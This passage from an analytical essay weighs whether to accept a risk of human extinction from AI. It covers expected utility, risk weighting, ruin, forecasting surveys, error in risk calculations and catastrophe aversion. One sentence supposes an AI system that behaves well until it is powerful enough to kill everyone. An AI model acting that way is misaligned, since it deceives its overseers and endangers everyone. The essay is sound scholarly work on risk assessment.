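Keren writes that independence from long-run considerations is a fundamental postulate of utility theory. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the theory from a person's preferences between single gambles. They assumed that the person can compare any two gambles, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. They also assumed that mixing two gambles with the same chance of some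 third outcome doesn't change which one the person prefers. They proved, without assuming that any gamble is repeated, that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

The theory can therefore handle a gamble on survival. Let extinction have a utility of 0 and a splendid future with AI a utility of 1. If a person would accept at most a 2 percent chance of extinction for that future, which is roughly Aaronson's position, then continuing without AI has a utility of 0.98 to them. A gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction has an expected utility of only 0.90, so they should refuse it, and they don't need to imagine humanity taking it 100 times to see why. The expected number of deaths may be a poor guide to such a choice, but that is because it leaves out how much people care about the different outcomes.

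The last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions, called independence, is the most disputed. People who prefer the certain $60 in one choice and the 20 percent chance of $100 in the other violate it, but some philosophers think they may be rational.

### Risk-weighted utility

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may care about how a gamble's possible outcomes are spread, as well as about their average. On her theory, we start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that much. If we write r(p) for this weight, a gamble with two outcomes is worth

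u(worst) + r(p) × [u(best) − u(worst)],

where u is utility and p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person gives improvements less weight than their probability, for example r(p) = p².

Suppose a woman uses the squared weight and values every dollar equally. She values Samuelson's bet at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25 and refuses it. She values two bets at −$12.50, three at about $9 and 100 at about $4,150. She therefore refuses one bet but accepts 100, as Samuelson's colleague did, even though money does not become less valuable to her as she grows richer.

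The same weighting gives a 90 percent chance of survival a weight of 0.81, so she treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as an expected-utility maximiser would treat a 19 percent chance. If continuing without AI has a utility of 0.98 to her, she will accept at most about a 1 percent chance of extinction, half of what an expected-utility maximiser with the same values would accept.

Whether this kind of caution favours preserving humanity depends on what a person thinks the worst outcome is. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that the same weighting could lead someone to prefer extinction if they fear a long and miserable future more.

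In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), the philosopher Johanna Thoma objects that Buchak's theory is not a true alternative to expected utility theory. People make many risky choices in a lifetime. If a rational person considers them together, good and bad results largely cancel out, and the two theories give nearly the same advice. For example, the woman above values a single bet at −$25, but values each of 100 bets taken together at about $41.50, close to the expected $50. If she may instead consider each choice separately, her decisions depend on how she happens to divide up her life, and the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

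Thoma's objection is convincing for ordinary bets and investments. It is much weaker for extinction, because no set of other choices could make up for such a large loss. Someone who accepts the objection could still be cautious about extinction in the way that Buchak allows.

### Ruin

If a gamble can end in ruin, a loss after which no further play is possible, playing it once is safer than playing it repeatedly. Samuelson's colleague wanted 100 plays because he could win back a $100 loss on later tosses and would almost certainly finish ahead. Suppose instead that each play carries an independent 10 percent chance of ruin. The chance of still being in the game after n plays is 0.9^n, which is 35 percent after ten plays and less than 1 percent after 44. The 100 plays the colleague wanted would almost certainly ruin him.

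An average can hide this danger. If a game has a 90 percent chance of increasing a player's wealth by half and a 10 percent chance of taking all of it, each play raises expected wealth by 35 percent. After 50 plays, the average wealth of a large group of players is more than three million times what they started with, but about one in 200 players hold all of the money and the rest have nothing.

Drivers face ruin too, since a driver who dies cannot make up for it on later trips. People accept the danger because the risk per trip is tiny and they want to get somewhere. The law of large numbers has little to do with their choice. Averages are more useful to insurers and governments, who can predict roughly how many people will die on the roads each year and plan for it.

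Samuelson argued that insurance companies reduce risk more by dividing it among more people than by insuring more ships. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss. If it also has twice as many owners, each is safer because each holds a smaller share in every ship. Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets that each risked $1 to win $2, which would have limited the colleague's possible loss to $100. Humanity cannot divide the risk of extinction this way, because it cannot stake one percent of its survival at a time or pass part of the risk to anyone else.

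Extinction may be an enormous loss, but we need to give it a finite weight to compare one small risk with another. Whelan notes that people with some standard utility functions would refuse any gamble that might take nearly all their wealth, however small the chance. If we treated extinction this way, as infinitely bad, we would face the paralysis objection again, since even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe.

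### Peters and the time average

The physicist Ole Peters argues that economists often use the wrong kind of average. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), he considers a coin toss that increases a player's wealth by 50 percent on heads and reduces it by 40 percent on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5 percent per toss, so a player who starts with $100 has an expected wealth of about $13,000 after 100 tosses. But a player who gets 50 heads and 50 tails ends up with $100 × 1.5^50 × 0.6^50, or about 52 cents. Only 14 percent of players get the 56 or more heads needed to come out ahead.

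The expected value is an average over many players, a few of whom become extremely rich. The time average is the rate at which one player's wealth grows over a long series of tosses, which here is a loss of about 5 percent per toss. A process is ergodic if the two averages agree. Peters points out that each of us lives only one life and cannot share in the winnings of other possible players, so we should care about the time average. On his view, declining the gamble is not irrational.

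Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied in 2020 that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. Maximising the time average in Peters's gamble is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. Expected utility theory allows people to value money this way but does not require it. In a 1979 article, Samuelson rejected the idea that everyone should maximise long-run growth.

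*In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, also sides with the economists. It grants that people dislike uncertainty, but assumes that the stake is an extra $100 and not the last $100 a person will ever have. Under that assumption, the expected return is positive and the risk is low, so economists would recommend taking the bet. A player who bet a new $100 on each of 100 tosses would have an 86 percent chance of coming out ahead.

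Players can also avoid the problem by holding some money back. The Kelly formula gives the share of their wealth that gamblers should bet to make it grow as fast as possible. The investment firm Elm Wealth (2016) explains that someone who bets too much may never recover from a run of bad luck. In Peters's gamble the best share is a quarter, and a typical player who bets that much gains about 0.6 percent per toss.

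The economists are right that Peters's gamble is a bad one mainly for people who must repeatedly bet everything they own. But he is right that an average over many possible players may be a poor guide to what will happen to any one of them. This applies to humanity, which cannot hold part of itself back and has only one history. However, his time average gives no useful limit on extinction risk. A single round that reduces wealth to zero wipes out all past growth and prevents any in the future, so a player who cared only about long-run growth would refuse even a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin in each round.

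### One gamble with everyone's survival

Nobody can defend a risk of extinction on the grounds that such gambles turn out well on average, because if humanity lost one, it would not exist to benefit from the others. But the gamble may still be justified. A patient with a fatal illness may sensibly choose an operation that has a 10 percent chance of killing her, even though she will have it only once, because she would probably die of the illness without it.

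We can make the same comparison for AI, leaving aside whether anyone has the right to make the choice for everyone else. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 percent with advanced AI and 3 percent without it, and extinction has a utility of 0. Someone who maximises expected utility should accept AI if the utility of surviving with it is more than about 8 percent higher than the utility of surviving without it (0.97/0.90 ≈ 1.08). For someone who uses Buchak's squared weights, it would have to be about 16 percent higher.

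If the chance of extinction without AI were 15 percent, both of them should accept AI even if it did nothing to improve life for the survivors. Humanity has only one chance without AI as well, so having only one chance is not by itself a reason to reject AI. People who reject it can still argue that the risk without AI is low, or that waiting would make AI safer, but they need evidence for those claims.

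## Probabilities with and without a record of past cases

Claims that the risk of extinction would be low without AI, or that waiting would make AI safer, depend on probabilities that nobody can look up. The risk of a fatal airline accident, by contrast, can be estimated from past flights. The International Air Transport Association counted 40.6 million flights in 2024, of which seven had fatal accidents, or about one in 6 million. Because seven is a small number, the underlying risk could plausibly be as high as one in 3 million or as low as one in 14 million, but the record rules out a risk of one in ten.

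Passengers also benefit when people use the record to correct mistakes. Regulators certify a new airliner only if the manufacturer shows that any failure that would destroy it is extremely improbable, which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. These calculations can be wrong. Regulators had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that faulty sensor readings had made the flight-control software push the nose down. Regulators grounded the aircraft around the world, and Boeing changed the software.

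AI may also cause accidents that people can learn from. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Some forecasters thought such events would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. That is plausible if dangerous systems fail on a small scale first, but if a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to kill everyone, nobody would be left to investigate.

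### "It has never happened"

Humanity's survival so far also can't serve as a record for estimating the risk of extinction, because anyone looking back over our history would find that we had survived, whether the risk was one in a million per century or one in two. In the same way, no living driver has died in a crash, whether he drives carefully or drunk. A poll of living drivers would put the death rate at zero. We know the real rate only because other people count the dead, but nobody outside humanity counts human extinctions.

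Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Given that somebody is here to look, an unbroken record of survival is certain whether the risk is high or low, so we cannot use the record to tell which is true. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

This argument has critics. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, judged from the start, a long history of survival was more likely if the risk was low than if it was high. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used about 200,000 years of human survival to calculate that the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000 per year. They also tested whether selection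 effects had distorted this result and thought it unlikely.

Even without selection effects, we could learn little about AI from humanity's survival record, because it includes no centuries with superintelligence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the record to support a narrower claim, that if humanity dies out in the next century, human activity will probably be the cause. Nature has changed little in 10,000 years and has not wiped us out in that time. The record is also fairly short. If the risk were 3 percent per century, humanity would still have had about a 5 percent chance of surviving all 100 centuries.

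### The survey behind the 10 percent

Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore depend on judgement. The figure in the aeroplane essay comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two major machine learning conferences in 2021. Of these, 17 percent (738) replied, some only in part.

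Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions. The question that matches the essay asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 162 answers was 10 percent. The essay's "half the engineers" are therefore half of 162 people, and the 162 were fewer than 4 percent of the researchers AI Impacts had contacted.

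Another 149 people answered a question with "future AI advances" in place of the loss of control, and their median answer was 5 percent. This question covers every way AI could cause such a disaster, so its answer should be at least as high as the other. AI Impacts suggested that the lower figure could be due to chance or to a tendency to find a more detailed story more believable.

The 2023 survey makes it less likely that the difference between the two questions is due to chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports 2,778 responses from researchers who had published at six venues. The medians were again 5 percent for AI in general and 10 percent for loss of control, this time with 1,321 and 661 answers. The averages were 16.2 and 19.4 percent, and the gap between them was about 2.7 times its standard error. If the 2023 essay had used the broader question,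 half of the engineers in its analogy would have given the aeroplane at least a 5 percent chance of crashing.

The low response rate is a more common criticism. *Scientific American*'s "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" suggested that the 2023 survey might have been biased towards alarm. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that the result did not come from worried researchers volunteering in large numbers.

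Because the question combines extinction with disempowerment, Grace cannot tell how much of the respondents' 5 percent is for extinction, though some written comments suggest that the share is low.

Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' forecast dates for human-level AI moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the question, but their median estimate of the danger did not change. They may have thought the date made no difference to the risk, or many of them may have chosen 5 or 10 percent as a round number for "unlikely but worrying".

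### How far the answers move

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked smaller groups to think about the question for longer. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that both sides had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither had materially changed the other's views.

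In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* defines existential catastrophe broadly, to include very low well-being as well as extinction. The institute's 2026 survey asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years.

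| People asked | What AI does | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 and 2023 | Causes extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2022 and 2023 | The same, through loss of control | No date | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Causes extinction or severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
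| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |

Who answers the question affects these estimates more than how it is worded. The worried group's estimate is more than 160 times the sceptics', although both answered the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives another example. The audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. People who attend an evening event on existential risk are not a random sample of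 any wider population.

Wording can matter even more than this for people who are not used to small probabilities. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and given examples, such as the chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that the researchers whose median estimate was 5 percent had such tiny probabilities in mind. A researcher who meant 0.0001 percent would probably have typed 0 or 1, and respondents who had thought more about AI gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of the others.

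An estimate of the probability of catastrophe can also depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. A financial loss of more than $100 billion would count as catastrophic, so the result provides almost no information about the probability of extinction.

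Estimates from individuals are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, a former Google DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Someone could agree with Williams and still expect humanity to survive if they expect governments to act.

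### What a probability of extinction means

When an airline gives the chance of a crash, it can mean the share of flights that crash. There is no such share for extinction, so a forecaster who gives it a 10 percent chance is usually stating a degree of belief. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti explained how bets could measure such beliefs. If you think an event has a 10 percent chance, you should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens.

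Bets also show why some sets of beliefs are mistaken. Suppose a man gives a 10 percent chance to extinction through loss of control of AI, but only 5 percent to extinction through AI of any kind. He will pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first happens, and sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the second happens for 5 cents. He loses 5 cents if neither happens, and also if people lose control of AI and die out, because the payouts then cancel. If AI kills everyone in some other way, he loses the 5 cents and owes a dollar. The two groups in the 2022 survey were different people, so neither was inconsistent, but one person could not consistently hold both median views.

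Nobody can collect winnings after humanity dies out, so a person who bets on extinction has to receive the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Interest aside, the bet is good for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of extinction by then is more than 50 percent.

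We can check most forecasters for calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events to which they give a 10 percent chance should happen. We can't check forecasts of extinction this way, because nobody would be left to record it and we would learn little from surviving. Survival is likely whether the risk is 10 percent or 0.01 percent, so observing it favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

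Researchers can still check whether the people who give these estimates are good at predicting other things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares forecasts from the 2022 tournament with outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use it to decide whom to believe about extinction.

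On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, while the experts gave 24.6 percent. Superforecasters thought there was only a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that year. This is some reason to distrust their low estimates of extinction risk, as far as those depended on slow progress. But a person can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

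### Whether governments should use the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who have long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on any of these numbers. They accept that companies and researchers may find forecasts useful, but think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation that reasonable people could accept.

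Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers use past cases, and their estimates of a driver's risk might differ by 20 percent depending on which accidents they count. Astronomers use both past cases and theory. They have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can estimate the frequency of large ones from these because they understand how frequency varies with size. Forecasters with neither past cases nor a theory have only their judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that those in the 2022 tournament had mostly reasoned from stories about what AI might do.

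A good track record on other questions does not solve this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would get a better Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy.

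That number is so large mainly because almost none of those events are rare. If a forecaster instead gives a 1 percent chance to each of 500 unrelated events, and the forecasts are right, the chance that none happens is only 0.7 percent. A few hundred questions could therefore expose a habit of overestimating rare events. The harder problem is that none of those questions would resemble extinction, and a forecaster who is good at predicting earthquakes or coups may be bad at predicting the effects of superintelligence.

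Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives no chance to something that then happens, which encourages higher guesses. These suspicions are reasonable, but when the superforecasters were wrong about AI progress, they underestimated it.

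Grace replies that governments cannot avoid guessing. A government that leaves AI alone is betting that the risk is small or that regulation would not help, even if it never writes down a number. She argues that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She agrees that the informed guesses are rough, and recommends studying the danger more carefully rather than acting on the exact figures.

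If the numbers are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say, nobody can use them to show that the risk is negligible either. The estimates are too rough to settle a decision that depends on the difference between 1 and 5 percent. Someone who accepts Aaronson's limit of 2 percent would let AI development continue if they relied on the tournament's superforecasters, but not if they relied on its AI experts. The estimates are still good evidence against the claim that everyone who understands AI thinks extinction is impossible, which is mainly how Grace uses them.

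### When the calculation may be wrong

Some risks come with a calculation that makes them look tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or somebody may have made a slip in the arithmetic. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the disaster, then

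P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious error, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The possibility of error adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about a thousand times the calculated figure. A more precise calculation that gave one in a trillion would leave the total almost unchanged. To reduce it, we would have to check the argument or find a separate one.

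Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that his argument was wrong, and a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe if it was, the total would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times larger. The expected loss would still be less than a hundredth of one life.

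Physicists also argued separately that cosmic rays have hit the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider can produce, and the planet is still here. Observation selection weakens this argument, since we could not have observed the Earth destroyed. But cosmic rays also hit white dwarf stars, and we can see old ones that have survived. Our existence does not depend on those stars, so their survival is better evidence.

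The same reasoning lowers large estimates. Suppose an argument implies that AI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, but we think the argument has only a 40 percent chance of being sound and would put the risk at 1 percent if it is unsound. The total risk is then about 21 percent. People who cite Ord and colleagues to raise a tiny risk estimate should also accept this reasoning when it lowers a large one.

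The physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb faced this problem. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion might become hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a report dated 1946, the year after the first test. They compared the energy that the reactions would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always greater. They still asked for further work, as Häggström mentions, because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Their concern was the kind of error Ord and colleagues describe.

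In a popular version of the story, the physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. This version comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, who led part of the project. In her account, Compton would have stopped if the risk exceeded three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later denied that there had been any such probability and maintained that ignition was impossible.

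Bethe's account fits the calculation better. Comparing two amounts of energy gives a safety margin, not a probability, so a figure like three in a million could only have been a guess at the chance of a mistake. Scientists at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, made such a mistake in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

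AI developers are in a weaker position than the physicists of 1945, who knew which reactions could release energy and could measure how often they happened. Developers have no comparable way to calculate whether a future AI system will try to kill people, or whether it could. Someone who tells the public that the risk is one in a billion therefore has no calculation, even a flawed one, to support that figure.

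### What "the engineers say" gets right

The essay's engineers built the aircraft they are worried about. They would have tested its wings and engines, so a 10 percent estimate from them would suggest they had found something wrong. The researchers in the 2022 survey had published papers on machine learning, but AI Impacts asked them about systems nobody had built. Many had no special knowledge of how such systems might go wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. The phrase "the engineers say" also suggests agreement, but a quarter of the 2022 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI at zero.

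Engineers can be right about a risk without a long record of accidents. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues gave before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. They had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in the booster rockets, and they also had no large statistical trials. Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

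The shuttle engineers had evidence that AI researchers lack, since they had examined damaged seals from earlier flights. Their warning was also easy to act on. NASA could have waited for a warmer day, which would have been sensible whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 20. A long delay to AI would do much more harm, possibly including the deaths of patients whom it could have cured, so a rough estimate is a weaker basis for delaying AI than it was for postponing a launch.

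## Separate deaths and one disaster that kills everyone

Even an exact estimate of each person's risk would leave out how many people die together. Suppose humanity faces one of two dangers. In case A, a lottery picks a tenth of the world's eight billion people, and everyone picked dies. In case B, there is a 10 percent chance that everyone dies and a 90 percent chance that nobody does. In both cases, each person has a 10 percent chance of dying and the expected number of deaths is 800 million.

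Extinction from AI would be one disaster that kills everyone, while most of the risks people compare it with cause separate deaths. Road accidents, for example, kill about 1.2 million people worldwide each year, and the number changes little from year to year. Converting a 10 percent chance of extinction into car trips therefore replaces a single disaster with something like separate deaths, which is harmless only if the two are equally bad. Jones (2023) admits in *The A.I. Dilemma* that his economic model assumes they are. An individual has a 10 percent chance of dying in either case, but Jones notes that many people feel the two cases are different.

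In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) call a preference for A "catastrophe aversion" and a preference for B "catastrophe acceptance." They define one risk as more catastrophic than another if the average number of deaths is the same but the possible numbers are more spread out. A and B are the extremes, since no risk with an average of 800 million deaths is less catastrophic than A or more catastrophic than B.

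### Sharing one fate

There is a good case for preferring B. It leaves a 90 percent chance that nobody dies, whereas A is certain to kill 800 million people, about ten times as many as the Second World War did. Most survivors of A would also be grieving, whereas B would leave no one bereaved because it kills either everyone or no one. Under A, a person with 20 close friends and relatives would have only a 12 percent chance of losing none of them.

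In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling described a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has a fatal defect, but nobody knows which. Each person has a 1 in 4 chance of dying, however the family divides itself. If they take separate planes, exactly one will die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a 75 percent chance that they all live. Schelling thought that society should encourage them to fly together.

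A also leaves people with unequal outcomes. The lottery is fair beforehand, but afterwards a tenth of humanity is dead and the rest are alive. Rheinberger and Treich point out that outcomes are most equal when everybody dies or nobody does.

Treating people equally can conflict with avoiding catastrophes, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 for independent risks. Suppose two villagers must bear risks of death that add up to 20 percent. If one bears the whole risk, they never both die. If each bears 10 percent, there is a 1 percent chance that both die, and the chance that neither dies rises from 80 to 81 percent. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way, so preferring the equal division means preferring the more catastrophic risk. Peter Fishburn examined the same conflict in 1984. In 1991 he and Rakesh Sarin defined equality after the event in much the same way as Rheinberger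 and Treich define catastrophe.

Keeney's theorem does not settle the choice between A and B, because the deaths in them are not independent and everyone already bears the same risk. The choice depends on how we judge the results. In 2012 Luc Bovens and Marc Fleurbaey discussed ways of judging life-or-death prospects that give extra weight to whoever ends up worse off. A method Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 replaces each possible outcome with an equally good one in which everyone fares the same, and then takes the average. Let life be worth 1 and death 0, and use square roots to give the badly off extra weight. In A the average square root is 0.9, so the outcome is as good as one in which everybody has 0.9², or 0.81. In B everybody has 1 with a probability of 90 percent and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.9, so this method ranks B above A.

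Equality seems the weakest reason for preferring B. If B goes badly, people are equal only because they are all dead, which benefits nobody. The high chance that everyone lives and the absence of grief are better reasons. Fleurbaey's calculation also treats the end of humanity as eight billion individual zeros, so it leaves out whatever depends on somebody surviving.

### What survivors preserve

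The president and vice-president of the United States do not travel together, although sharing a plane would give them the best chance of both arriving safely. The country accepts a higher chance of losing one of them to make losing both at once very unlikely.

Humanity has a similar reason to prefer A, because people could recover from it, while the disaster in B would leave no survivors. After A, 7.2 billion people would still be alive, about as many as in 2013, and they would still have governments, hospitals, languages and children. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the population recovered within about two centuries.

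Sunstein argued in 2007 that very large losses deserve extra weight. He compared a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he thought that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population at the time, would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that extinction is uniquely bad. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old, the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and the surviving 1 percent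 could have an enormous number of descendants.

We can apply Parfit's reasoning to A and B by supposing that humanity would otherwise have ten more generations, each as large as today's population, and that the population soon recovers from A. The loss from A is then a tenth of one generation, while the expected loss from B is a tenth of eleven generations, so B is 11 times worse. As Thorstad points out, later dangers limit how many future generations we can count on, but B is worse than A even if we expect only one more.

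This argument assumes that it is bad for people never to exist. Some philosophers deny this, because a person who is never born is not there to be harmed. If they are right, most of the case for A disappears, though people alive today may still want to have grandchildren and to have their work outlast them. So people who disagree about A and B mainly disagree about how much future people matter. Someone who gives future people no weight can reasonably prefer B, but anyone who gives them even modest weight should prefer A.

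### Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad

In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave members of the British and American public and British students a version of Parfit's comparison between no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. In the basic version, fewer than a quarter of respondents thought the difference between the two catastrophes was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the one that kills 80 percent.

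People who focus on deaths have good reason to answer this way, because going from no catastrophe to one that kills 80 percent of people adds four times as many deaths as going from 80 percent to everyone. Schubert and colleagues concluded that respondents were thinking of the immediate death and suffering, and they tested this by changing the question. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, or when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. When the researchers added that survivors would go on to a future far better than today's, about three-quarters found extinction uniquely bad.

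The last result suggests that many people accept Parfit's reasoning when they picture a good future. It also shows that their answers depend heavily on what the question brings to mind, so answers to the basic version are weak evidence that people have considered future generations and dismissed them.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader contrasted the study by Schubert and colleagues with a survey in which most people said future generations matter as much as the present one. The two findings are compatible, because a person can believe we should not poison the water of people who will live in 2200 without believing we must make sure anyone is alive then.

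Matthew Coleman, Lucius Caviola and colleagues later questioned 2,541 people in the United States and China. Most thought society should spend much more on preventing extinction, but did not put it above every other problem. The median American respondent estimated a 5 percent chance of extinction this century, and thought the chance would have to be about 30 percent before preventing it should be society's highest priority.

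### Evidence from smaller disasters

Regulators have long assumed that the public is averse to catastrophe. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare severe ones.

Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, found that only 20 percent of 222 London Underground passengers agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Another 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. Given a fixed safety budget, 23 percent would have spent it preventing large accidents. Passengers valued safety more highly on the Underground than on the roads, but Jones-Lee and Loomes attributed the difference entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility, not to the possibility of a catastrophe.

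Most other studies have found similar results. Of the 19 results in Rheinberger and Treich's review, 13 showed catastrophe acceptance, three showed aversion and three were mixed. One of the three aversion results came from a sample of only 22 senior French officials. Another concerned nuclear power, which people tend to dread. In the third, 100 of 118 people would have sacrificed one person to save 99 others rather than let all 100 run a 1 percent risk. When other researchers repeated the question, however, 42 of 53 people preferred the shared risk.

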